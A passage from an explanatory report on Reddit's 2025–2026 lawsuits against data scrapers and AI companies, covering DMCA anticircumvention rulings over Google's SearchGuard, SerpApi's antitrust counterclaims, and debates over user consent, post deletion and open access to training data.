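The second lawsuit concerns companies that allegedly got Reddit posts without visiting Reddit. On 22 October 2025, Reddit sued SerpApi, a Texas company that turns search results into structured data, in federal court in Manhattan. It also sued the Lithuanian company Oxylabs, another scraping business called AWMProxy, and Perplexity. The case has gone ahead without AWMProxy, which Reddit has been unable to find.

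Reddit alleges in its complaint that the three scraping companies know it blocks scrapers and take its posts from Google's search results instead. They allegedly collected almost three billion results pages containing Reddit text, links, images or videos in two weeks of July 2025. Reddit accuses Perplexity of buying the data from at least one of the companies and using it to answer questions.

To support this account, Reddit published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach. The post's content appeared in Perplexity's results within hours, according to a press report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Reddit Files Lawsuit Accusing ‘Data Scraper’ Companies of Stealing Its Information* (2025). If the post could not be reached any other way, this is strong evidence that Perplexity obtained Reddit text through Google, but it doesn't show which company supplied the text.

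The lawsuit relies on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works or to supply tools for doing so. Congress passed the law in 1998, when film and music companies were worried about people breaking the locks on digital copies. The law lets "any person injured" sue, which is a major advantage for Reddit because the plaintiff need not own the copyright.

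PPC Land's *Texas API firm strikes back after Google's DMCA web scraping lawsuit* puts the possible damages at $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If each of the three billion pages counted as a separate act, the minimum would be nearly $600 billion. No court is likely to award anything close to that, but a company like SerpApi, with reported annual revenue of several million dollars, could not survive paying even a tiny fraction of it.

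The technical measure at the centre of the case is Google's SearchGuard, which tries to distinguish people from automated programs before showing them search results. Reddit alleges that SerpApi gets past it by making automated requests look like those of ordinary users.

Reddit's own robots.txt file would have been a poor basis for the claim. In December 2025, Sidney Stein, another judge in the same federal court, dismissed a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI. He held that crawling a website in defiance of robots.txt does not violate section 1201 (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). Google introduced SearchGuard only in January 2025, and Reddit's lawyer has conceded that Reddit is not alleging valid DMCA claims for 2024.

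SerpApi and Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case. SerpApi argued that Reddit had only a non-exclusive licence to the posts it was trying to protect. Perplexity said that buying scraped data is not circumvention, and objected that a "daisy chain" of steps separated it from any wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026).

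### The ruling of 31 July 2026

Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case proceed. As is usual at this stage, he asked whether Reddit's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) gives the fullest account of his reasoning.

Engelmayer first held that Reddit had suffered injuries that allow it to sue. Reddit wrote tens of thousands of posts and comments itself, so it owns some of the copyrights at stake. It could plausibly claim to have lost profits, because Perplexity had no reason to buy a licence while SerpApi's tool was available. Engelmayer also took the harm to Reddit's reputation seriously. People discuss addiction, fertility and trauma on Reddit partly because they can delete what they wrote, and scraping undermines that protection.

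The defendants argued that SearchGuard can't "control access" to text that any human can read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a facial-recognition system that opens the door of a house to residents but not to other visitors. The comparison favors Reddit, since a house admits a few chosen people and Google's results are open to almost everyone. A shop that serves any customer but turns away robots would be a closer comparison. But a shop can enforce that rule, and the defendants still have to explain why the DMCA would not protect a barrier that keeps out only machines.

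Section 1201 also requires that the barrier operate with the copyright owner's authority. Engelmayer found it plausible that this authority passed from users to Reddit and then to Google. Users give Reddit rights in their posts through the User Agreement, and Reddit alleges that its contract with Google restricts how Google may use the posts and requires Google to protect them from unauthorized access. In his view, the owners didn't need to approve SearchGuard specifically, as long as they had broadly authorized measures to control access.

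SerpApi has a good objection to this part of the argument. Reddit's privacy policy tells users that they are directing the company to share their information "publicly and freely". A user who read that might be surprised to learn they had also authorized Google to block programs from accessing their posts. SerpApi can raise this later, when Reddit has to prove its allegations.

Engelmayer rejected Perplexity's argument that it only bought data, because Reddit alleges that Perplexity chose the settings for the searches and ran them itself. He treated this as using a circumvention tool, which section 1201 forbids separately from supplying one. He also rejected SerpApi's argument that the excerpts in search results are too short for copyright. The rule that excludes short phrases from copyright applies to names, titles and slogans, not to passages of several sentences.

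Reddit lost three claims. One concerned tools for bypassing measures that stop people from copying a work once they have access to it. SearchGuard isn't such a measure, because it controls who sees the results but not what they do with them. The other two were for unfair competition and unjust enrichment under New York law, and Engelmayer held that copyright law preempted both. A claim that the defendants had conspired to bypass SearchGuard survived.

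His decision on unjust enrichment is hard to reconcile with Thompson's, even though the cases arose under different states' laws and at different procedural stages. She thought that bypassing safeguards made the claim different from a copyright claim, and he disagreed. Stein had also found that copyright law preempted Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim, and Alsup had reached the same result for X's claim through conflict preemption. Reddit's unjust enrichment claim against Anthropic therefore looks like one of its weaker ones.

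ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI lawsuits, reported that in a later ruling Engelmayer also allowed the main circumvention claim against Oxylabs to continue. Oxylabs is based in Lithuania, but he found that Reddit had alleged enough activity in the US.

### Why Google's own suit went differently

Google also sued SerpApi over SearchGuard, which is Google's own technology, in December 2025. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed Google's complaint in July 2026, the same month Engelmayer let Reddit's proceed.

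PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* describes the two reasons Gonzalez Rogers gave. First, section 1201 protects only access to copyrighted works, and some search results contain no copyrighted material, so she permanently dismissed the claims about those results. Second, for the other results, Google had not alleged facts showing that SearchGuard operated with the copyright owners' authority.

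Google alleged only that it had licences, while Reddit described terms in its agreement with Google that limit use and require protection. Engelmayer relied on this difference when he distinguished the two cases, so the results don't show that the judges disagreed about the law. *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google added licensing terms to its complaint in August. SerpApi asked Gonzalez Rogers to dismiss the case for good. Oxylabs has since cited her dismissal of Google's claim in its own defence against Reddit.

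internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* advises other websites to write the duty to protect data into their licences. Reddit's agreement with Google is worth more than the fee because it supports the lawsuit against companies that took posts from Google. If the two companies don't renew it, Reddit may find it harder to bring the same claim over later scraping.

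The main rulings so far are as follows.

| Case | Ruling | Claims that could continue | Claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Corp. v. Bright Data | May and November 2024 | Access to X's systems, once revised | Copying and selling posts |
| Ziff Davis v. OpenAI | December 2025 | Copyright infringement in AI outputs, among others | Ignoring robots.txt; unjust enrichment |
| Reddit v. Anthropic | March 2026 | All five, in state court | None, but the ruling concerned only jurisdiction |
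| Google v. SerpApi | July 2026 | None without revision | Access to results with no copyrighted content, permanently |
| Reddit v. SerpApi | July 2026 | Bypassing SearchGuard; supplying tools to do so; conspiracy | Copy-control tools; unfair competition; unjust enrichment |

### Is the lawsuit a threat to the open web?

Mike Masnick, editor of the technology blog Techdirt, thinks Reddit's case against SerpApi is dangerous even for people who dislike AI companies. In his Techdirt article *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), he objects that Reddit holds no copyright in its users' posts and that the defendants scraped Google, which is not a party to the case. Perplexity usually links to the threads it draws on, much as a search engine does, so he thinks Reddit is in effect suing it for linking. He argues that if Reddit wins, the law will threaten search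 engines, archives and anyone else who builds on public web pages.

Reddit accuses Perplexity of running searches through a tool that defeats SearchGuard and of storing the excerpts. Perplexity could have linked to Reddit without doing either, so part of Masnick's objection answers a claim Reddit isn't making. Reddit's lack of copyright in its users' posts also matters less than he suggests, since Congress let anyone injured by a violation of section 1201 sue, and Reddit owns the copyright in the posts it wrote itself.

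Reddit's theory covers only those who bypass a technical barrier. A crawler that identifies itself and stops when a website blocks it does not do this, so Bing and Common Crawl, for example, would not face such a claim.

But Masnick is right to worry about people who have good reason to get past a barrier. Many large websites now check whether a visitor is human. If every such check counts as an access control, a researcher who copies public posts to study how a platform treats its users could owe damages for each page, even if the copying itself is fair use.

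How serious this danger is depends partly on whether a plaintiff must show a link between the circumvention and copyright infringement. Federal appeals courts disagree about this, and Engelmayer did not need to decide it because he thought Reddit had alleged such a link. If courts require one, researchers whose copying is fair use would have a reasonable defence. If they don't, section 1201 could give websites more power over public pages than copyright gives to the people who wrote the text.

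Perplexity has also raised the First Amendment, which protects free speech, as a defence.

### The antitrust counterclaims

SerpApi answered Reddit's remaining claims on 28 August 2026 and countersued. It accuses Reddit of monopolization under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and seeks triple damages. Rijo (2026) describes the 63-page filing in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*.

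SerpApi mainly complains that Reddit gives Google a robots.txt file that permits crawling and gives everyone else one that forbids it. As outside evidence, it cites a July 2024 test in which a director of the consultancy Merj used one of Google's tools and received a file that still allowed indexing. SerpApi also quotes Colin Hayhurst, Mojeek's chief executive, who said Reddit was "killing everything for search but Google".

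SerpApi emphasizes the six months between July 2024, when Reddit shut out other crawlers, and January 2025, when Google introduced SearchGuard. It argues that if Reddit had wanted to protect copyrights, the protection would have come first. The gap is good evidence that Reddit had a commercial motive, but it does little to answer the circumvention claim. That claim depends on what SearchGuard does and whether SerpApi bypassed it, not on why Reddit changed its robots.txt file.

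SerpApi has a commercial interest in defending the open web. In SerpApi's *Reddit promised its users an open internet then it closed the door*, its chief executive says the company is building its own search engine, which Reddit's arrangement with Google would put at a disadvantage. The post also discloses that SerpApi has donated to the Internet Archive, one of the organizations it presents as Reddit's victims. The chief executive denies selling access to Reddit content and says customers pay SerpApi to put public search results into a form that programs can read.

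Reddit has asked Engelmayer to dismiss the counterclaims, and he has paused discovery on them until he decides. In 2024, Reddit explained that other search companies had not accepted its conditions on AI training. That would be a reasonable defence if Reddit had offered them terms similar to Google's, and discovery could show whether it did.

US antitrust law usually lets a company choose its customers, even if the choice hurts competitors. SerpApi will also have to show that Reddit has monopoly power in some market, even though people discuss things on many other websites. It can argue that no other site has comparable conversations, and Reddit's similar statements to investors support that argument. But Google, the obvious monopolist in search, is not a defendant.

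SerpApi also asks the court to declare that Reddit violated its own privacy policy by limiting who can read posts that users wanted to share freely, according to MLex's *SerpApi accuses Reddit of monopolizing users' content in US case* (2026). SerpApi is using Reddit's own argument against it, since both companies now claim to be carrying out users' wishes.

### What the outcomes would mean for developers

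If Reddit wins its contract claim against Anthropic, a developer who knows a website's terms could owe damages for scraping its public pages, even if training on them is fair use. Other websites would have good reason to send AI companies their terms, so that the companies couldn't later deny having seen them. Large developers would probably buy more licences. Smaller developers and non-profits, which can't afford many licences, would have to rely on openly licensed text or on websites that permit crawling.

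A victory for Anthropic would help other developers most if it rested on conflict preemption. A platform's terms would then give it little power over the copying of public posts, and the remaining copyright claims would belong to the users. Reddit could still block crawlers and require logins, since Alsup made clear that platforms may restrict access by technical means. If Anthropic won only because Reddit could not prove harm or that Anthropic had agreed to the contract, other websites could bring similar claims with better evidence.

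The case against SerpApi matters more to companies that need current posts for live answers. If Reddit wins, bypassing a bot check could be more expensive than buying a licence, and a developer could not avoid liability by running searches through another company's paid tool. Buying a finished dataset may be safer, because Engelmayer's reasoning about Perplexity depended on the searches the company allegedly ran. A developer who knew how the seller had obtained the data might still face a conspiracy claim.

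The effect of a SerpApi win would depend on the court's reasoning. If an appeals court held that a barrier that lets every human through does not control access, websites would need passwords or something similar to use section 1201, which would give Reddit another reason to require logins. If SerpApi won because users never authorized SearchGuard, Reddit could add that authorization to its User Agreement and sue over later scraping.

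If the antitrust counterclaims succeed, Reddit might have to offer other search engines the access it gives Google. That would help companies such as Mojeek and SerpApi, but it would not necessarily let anyone train a model on the posts, because a court could require equal access for search and still let Reddit charge for training.

Developers who work from Pushshift's old dumps have less at stake in either case. They did not need to visit Reddit's website or get past SearchGuard to obtain the files, so neither of Reddit's theories fits them well, though the users who wrote the posts could still sue them for infringement.

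The defendants could also settle. Anthropic or Perplexity might license Reddit's data, as Google and OpenAI did, which would leave other developers as unsure of the law as they are now.

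## Users, rival developers and the arguments over platform control

The people who wrote the posts are not parties to Reddit's lawsuits, although Reddit and SerpApi both claim to be acting for them. Many users object that Reddit licenses their writing without asking or paying them. Defenders of the open web object to the barriers to access, which also keep out people who have never trained a model. Developers of open models fear that only the largest companies will be able to afford access to new posts.

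### Reddit's case

Reddit argues that somebody has to control bulk access to the posts and that it does this better than scrapers would. It says that licence fees help pay for the site, that contracts make licensees respect deletions, and that rich companies no longer get the posts for free. In 2024, Reddit objected to commercial companies taking posts in bulk "with no regard for user rights or privacy", according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*.

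Huffman also says that licensing can keep AI competitive. In an interview reported in PPC Land's *Reddit sues Anthropic as Huffman claims a third of OpenAI's training set*, he said, "We don't want one AI winner," and that he would rather deal with every model developer than sign an exclusive agreement.

The argument that Reddit needs API fees to fund the site is the weakest, because advertising brings in about 95% of its revenue. Its argument against giving data to rich companies for free is stronger, since Google and OpenAI used the data for free and now pay for it. But the payments go to Reddit and don't necessarily benefit the people who wrote the posts.

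### What users know and want

Payments to authors are rare across the market for training data. In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) examined 73 publicly disclosed deals and found six that mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the material. The disclosed payments came to $677.3 million. Only one of those six deals had a published amount, $2,500. Most deals did not disclose a price, so the true totals could be very different.

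Even a generous split would give each Reddit user very little. In the four quarters to September 2026, Reddit earned about $167 million from sources other than advertising, and its users write about 3.6 billion posts a year. If all of that revenue had come from licences and Reddit had passed on half, someone who wrote 500 posts would have received about $12. Users therefore have more at stake in consent than in the money.

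Reddit users also have little say over the use of their posts to train AI, and many accepted the site's licence years before anyone trained a chatbot. Surfshark (2026), a company that sells privacy software, found that Reddit gives users no way to opt out of AI training. Built In, a technology site, has instructions for opting out on Instagram, Facebook, X and LinkedIn. Users can leave Reddit, but its licence to the posts they have already written is perpetual. Gilbert, the Cornell researcher and r/AskHistorians moderator, told the Associated Press that many people feel helpless because there is "nowhere to go except just completely going offline".

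Polling suggests that most people with an opinion oppose training AI models on the open internet. In May 2024, YouGov asked 12,876 American adults whether AI companies should be allowed to do this. Of these, 44% said no and 20% said yes, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. YouGov's question included the statement that the internet contains "large amounts of copyrighted data", which may have encouraged people to say no. The poll also covered the general public, and Reddit's users may think differently.

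Many users don't know about the licences. Gilbert said that "the vast majority of people just have no idea", and Pinar Yildirim, a marketing professor, made the same point in Knowledge at Wharton's *Who Benefits in the Deal Between Reddit and OpenAI?*. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of complaints about AI on social media, quotes a person who had only just learned of a two-year-old partnership between an AI company and a platform. The study removed both names, so the platform may not have been Reddit.

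Even people who follow AI closely disagree about the use of posts as training data. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) analysed discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a subreddit for people who run open models on their own computers, and sorted 66 remarks about data by subject. Ten concerned the value of the work that goes into data, and one of these called unlicensed scraping "looting the commons". Six treated the use of posts as a fair exchange for a free website ("reddit doesn't cost me anything"). Another six defended a right to keep data open, and one of these came from a user who was "largely abandoning reddit" for that reason. The numbers are tiny, but they show that some users who dislike Reddit's policy want nobody to train on their posts without permission, while others want everybody to be able to.

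### Deleting posts in protest

The 2023 blackout is poor evidence of what users thought about AI training. *Reddit blackout announcements*, a collection of the notices displayed on 5,351 subreddits on 11 and 12 June, describes a protest about apps and moderators' tools, and a fear that Reddit would eventually remove its old interface.

Users who objected to AI training more often protested individually, by deleting their old posts or replacing them with gibberish. ABC News reported that this had little effect. Reddit did not try to punish them, which would have been hard because volunteer moderators decide much of what happens in their subreddits.

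Some users suspected Reddit of undoing their deletions. In a thread started by popcar2 on Lemmy, a network of independent discussion sites similar to Reddit, two people said that comments they had overwritten around the time of the 2023 changes had come back. Their deletion tools may simply have missed those comments. Thousands of subreddits were private during the blackout, so the tools could not reach the comments in them, and those comments became visible again when the subreddits reopened. Rate limits could also have made the tools skip some posts. The reports are anonymous and don't show which explanation is right.

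### A post deleted in 2024

Deleted posts are the best test of Reddit's claim to protect its users. For example, a user might have asked r/AmItheAsshole in 2022 whether they had been wrong to skip a sister's wedding, then deleted the post in 2024.

The text of a deleted post might even remain on Reddit. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, explains that the subreddit's moderators run a bot that copies each submission into a comment, so that people can still follow the discussion if the author deletes the submission. The copy leaves out the author's name, but the author can't delete it. Licensees presumably still receive it like any other comment.

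Reddit's licensed feed handles deletion of the original post better, because Reddit notifies licensees. But a licensee may have another copy from a web crawl or an old dump, which Reddit's notice may not cover. Redact's *Reddit sells your posts to train AI*, published by a company that sells a deletion tool, is therefore too optimistic in saying that deletion keeps users' posts "out of every future LLM training run".

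The Pushshift dump for that month in 2022 still contains the submission and its author's username. Pushshift's backlog of removal requests once exceeded a year, and a successful request did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

Pushshift's public dumps end before 2024, but other people have continued to make newer ones. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new AI models, used publicly available dumps of submissions up to December 2025. The study selected 849,603 submissions from 20 subreddits and discarded about 181,000 that users had deleted or moderators had removed. This kind of filter misses anything deleted after the archive copied it, unless the archive checks its posts again.

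A model already trained on the post doesn't change. Its developer can leave the post out of the next model's training data, but is very unlikely to retrain the current model over a single post. The author may still have less to fear from the model than from the dump, because anyone can search a dump for a username or an exact phrase, while a model seldom reproduces a particular post. It can happen, though. Oh and colleagues warn researchers that models may memorize personal data by accident.

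People who delete their posts are mostly worried about being recognized. Reagle checked submissions from March 2022 in three popular advice subreddits and found that users had deleted between 43% and 54% of them by August, compared with 20% in a group of technology subreddits. Most deletions came within a week of posting, but Pushshift often copied posts within a day.

Reagle also interviewed 30 people who had deleted posts, mostly in 2021. Eleven had not known that archives might keep the deleted posts, and six had. Sixteen said they were not concerned, four were mildly concerned and three moderately. They cared more about whether a reader could connect a post with their identity or their other posts. Reagle conducted the interviews before ChatGPT existed and asked about archives, not AI training. Only about 7% of the people he contacted replied, and those most anxious about their privacy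 may have been the least likely to answer.

A dataset can respect users' deletions without a licence. *RedCaps* (2021) describes a collection of captioned images that users uploaded to Reddit between 2008 and 2020. The dataset provides links to the images instead of copies, so anyone who downloads it after a user deletes a post will not get that image, though people who downloaded the image earlier can keep it. This method also makes research harder to repeat, because the dataset shrinks over time and teams that download it in different years will get different sets of images.

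For text, the same approach would mean sharing post identifiers and letting each researcher fetch the posts from Reddit. Reagle used the API in much this way to identify posts that users had deleted. When Reddit closes public access in March 2027, researchers without an agreement will lose this method, and people who hold old dumps will find it harder to remove posts that users have deleted. Reddit could offer a service that only shows whether a given post still exists, but Reagle points out that this would also help anyone who collects deleted messages on purpose.

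So Reddit's control does help users who delete posts, but only in the copies it can reach. Its restrictions can make the others worse.

### Bargaining as a group

No single user has much to offer Google, so some researchers want users to negotiate together. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose organizations that would represent large groups of people in talks with AI companies. These organizations could negotiate over payment, what a company may use the material for, and what it must report back.

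Information can be expensive to produce and almost free to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and the companies best able to collect and process it keep most of its value. A group that controls access to a large pool of text can demand a higher price. Vincent and colleagues want governments to confirm that bargaining as a group would not break antitrust law, which generally forbids independent sellers from fixing prices together.

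*Market Design for AI* (2026) models such a negotiation between an AI company and an intermediary acting for all the creators. In a simplified version that ignores the intermediary's costs and what creators could earn elsewhere, the company pays

$$T = \alpha(\Pi - \Pi_0)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the company's profit with the data, before it pays the creators, and $\Pi_0$ is its profit without a deal. The creators' bargaining power, $\alpha$, runs from 0 to 1. If a deal would add $100 million to the company's profit before that payment and the two sides have equal bargaining power, the creators get $50 million.

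Old copies weaken the creators' bargaining position by raising $\Pi_0$. If the company can get $80 million of that benefit from dumps it already has, only $20 million is left to negotiate over, and the creators' half falls to $10 million. This is one reason new posts are worth more in a negotiation than old ones.

Reddit's users have already licensed their posts to Reddit, so if they formed a union and refused to deal with Google, Google could still buy the posts from Reddit. The users would have to bargain with Reddit instead, and their main threat would be to stop posting or moderating. Moderators tried something similar in the 2023 blackout but failed.

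Collective bargaining also depends on keeping out anyone who doesn't pay. Vincent and colleagues advise information producers to prevent AI companies from gaining "backdoor access". A users' union that followed this advice might want the same crawler blocks that Reddit uses, though the union would at least be accountable to the people who wrote the posts.

### The open web

Critics of those blocks object that most of the people affected are bystanders to the dispute over AI training. The Internet Archive, small search engines such as Mojeek and people who read Reddit through RSS all lost access. Gilbert and Geurkink called public-interest research "collateral damage" of the dispute. Masnick's objection to the lawsuits is part of the same argument.

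Reddit can't see what a crawler's owner does with a page, so it is justified in asking for a promise not to train on the posts. The same concern is a weaker reason for blocking an archive that has made no AI product, even if AI companies have copied from it, and it doesn't explain why people should need an account to read posts.

The blocks also apply a single preference to millions of authors, a practice common elsewhere on the web. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) measured opt-outs from AI training on websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Under EU law, opting out is the rights holder's decision, but a large hosting company can set an opt-out by default for every site it runs. In the Czech and Slovak samples, one such default accounted for about three quarters of all opt-outs.

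Reddit users who object to AI can't take their posts out of Google's licence, and those who want their advice to be as widely available as possible can't let Common Crawl save it. A setting for each account or subreddit would give both groups what they want, at least for new copies, but it would leave Reddit with less to sell.

Defenders of the open web also have a problem, because open pages depended on visitors from Google. Heer, who is as critical of Reddit as of the AI companies, writes that Google built up its data and then "yanked away the entire reason everyone contributed to it". If AI summaries keep readers away, returning to the old rules would not restore the income that paid for open pages.

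### Does paid access favour the largest companies?

*Data Does Not Want to Be Free*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI soon after Reddit's 2023 announcement, predicted that charging for data would disadvantage smaller groups and concentrate power "among a handful of wealthy companies". *Web Data Diminishes*, from the same publisher, describes the fear that only rich developers will be able to afford good, up-to-date web data.

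The known deals fit this prediction. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals that Jia and colleagues collected, and Google in six. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) found a "relatively concentrated market" in its own list of 78. But it found that most licences were non-exclusive, as Huffman says he prefers, so a seller can supply several competing buyers. This helps a rival that can afford something like Google's reported $60 million a year, but not a university or a small non-profit.

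The argument that old copies give large companies an advantage is less convincing in Reddit's case. Large companies collected Reddit posts before the restrictions, but anyone could download Pushshift's dumps, which Ai2 used for Dolma. The large companies' advantage is in posts written since 2023.

Reddit's promise to respect deletions is the best part of its case, but it may be a bigger obstacle than price for open developers. The promise directly conflicts with releasing an open corpus, because anyone can download the text and Reddit can't make them delete a post when its author does. Under Reddit's research terms, a non-profit could get the posts for free and still be unable to release an open model.

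How much this harms competition is disputed. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a law journal article published by the free-market Mercatus Center, calls such fears "unjustified and overstated". It argues that existing antitrust law can deal with a company that uses its control of important data to exclude rivals, and that acting in advance could do harm. By contrast, *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues that regulators usually examine one market at a time and so miss how a company can use data from one business to strengthen another. Google, for example, runs the search engine that sends visitors to Reddit and also trains AI models on Reddit's posts.

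The experiments with open models support the Mercatus view for Reddit alone, because leaving out its posts lowered scores on standard tests little or not at all. Even free data would not make the competition equal. An article in Lawfare, a site about law and security, lists expert staff, computing power and energy as further barriers. Tech Policy Press' *Dismantling AI Data Monopolies Before It's Too Late* adds that the technology giants have huge private datasets. Reddit's charges somewhat increase an advantage that these companies already had.

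### X and Stack Overflow

Twitter, now called X, began charging for its API a few months before Reddit, at up to $42,000 a month. In 2025, it changed its developer terms to forbid others from training large AI models on its posts. Meanwhile, xAI, which Elon Musk also controls, trained its Grok models on those posts. Surfshark reports that X uses public posts for AI training by default, though X users, unlike Reddit users, can opt out.

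Users of both Reddit and X own their posts, but this has given them little influence over who trains AI on those posts. Reddit has no leading AI model of its own, so it earns more by selling the posts to several competing AI developers. X's owner can benefit from its users' posts without selling them, and has a reason to keep them from rivals. Other developers are still better off with a platform that charges a high price than with one that refuses to sell.

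Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, is the more revealing comparison because its users publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse their answers if they credit the authors and meet its other conditions. In 2023, the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, argued that AI developers were breaking the licence by training on the answers without credit, and said Stack Overflow would charge them. It signed agreements with Google and OpenAI the following year. According to TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal*, OpenAI got access to the site's API and feedback from its developers, and Stack Overflow got OpenAI's help with its own AI products.

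Some users tried to remove their work. A game designer called Ben could not delete his most popular answers, so he replaced them with a protest message. According to his post, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership*, moderators restored the answers within an hour and suspended his account for seven days. Chandrasekar put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds", out of 100 million users. The company's terms made users' contributions "perpetually and irrevocably licensed", and it kept popular answers because other programmers relied on them.

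The open licence was much more useful to rival developers than to the protesters. Ai2 could still use new Stack Exchange posts months after the OpenAI agreement, while it had no comparable source of new Reddit posts. But an author who publishes under an open licence can't withdraw permission from people who already have a copy, so Ben's answers would have remained available for training even if Stack Overflow had let him delete them.

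Open licensing also limits what a platform can charge. Stack Overflow can sell fast access, technical help and new answers, but its customers can get much of the older text elsewhere. Its bargaining position depends on programmers continuing to write new answers, and many of them now ask a chatbot instead of using the site. Reddit also depends on unpaid writers, though it has fared better so far.
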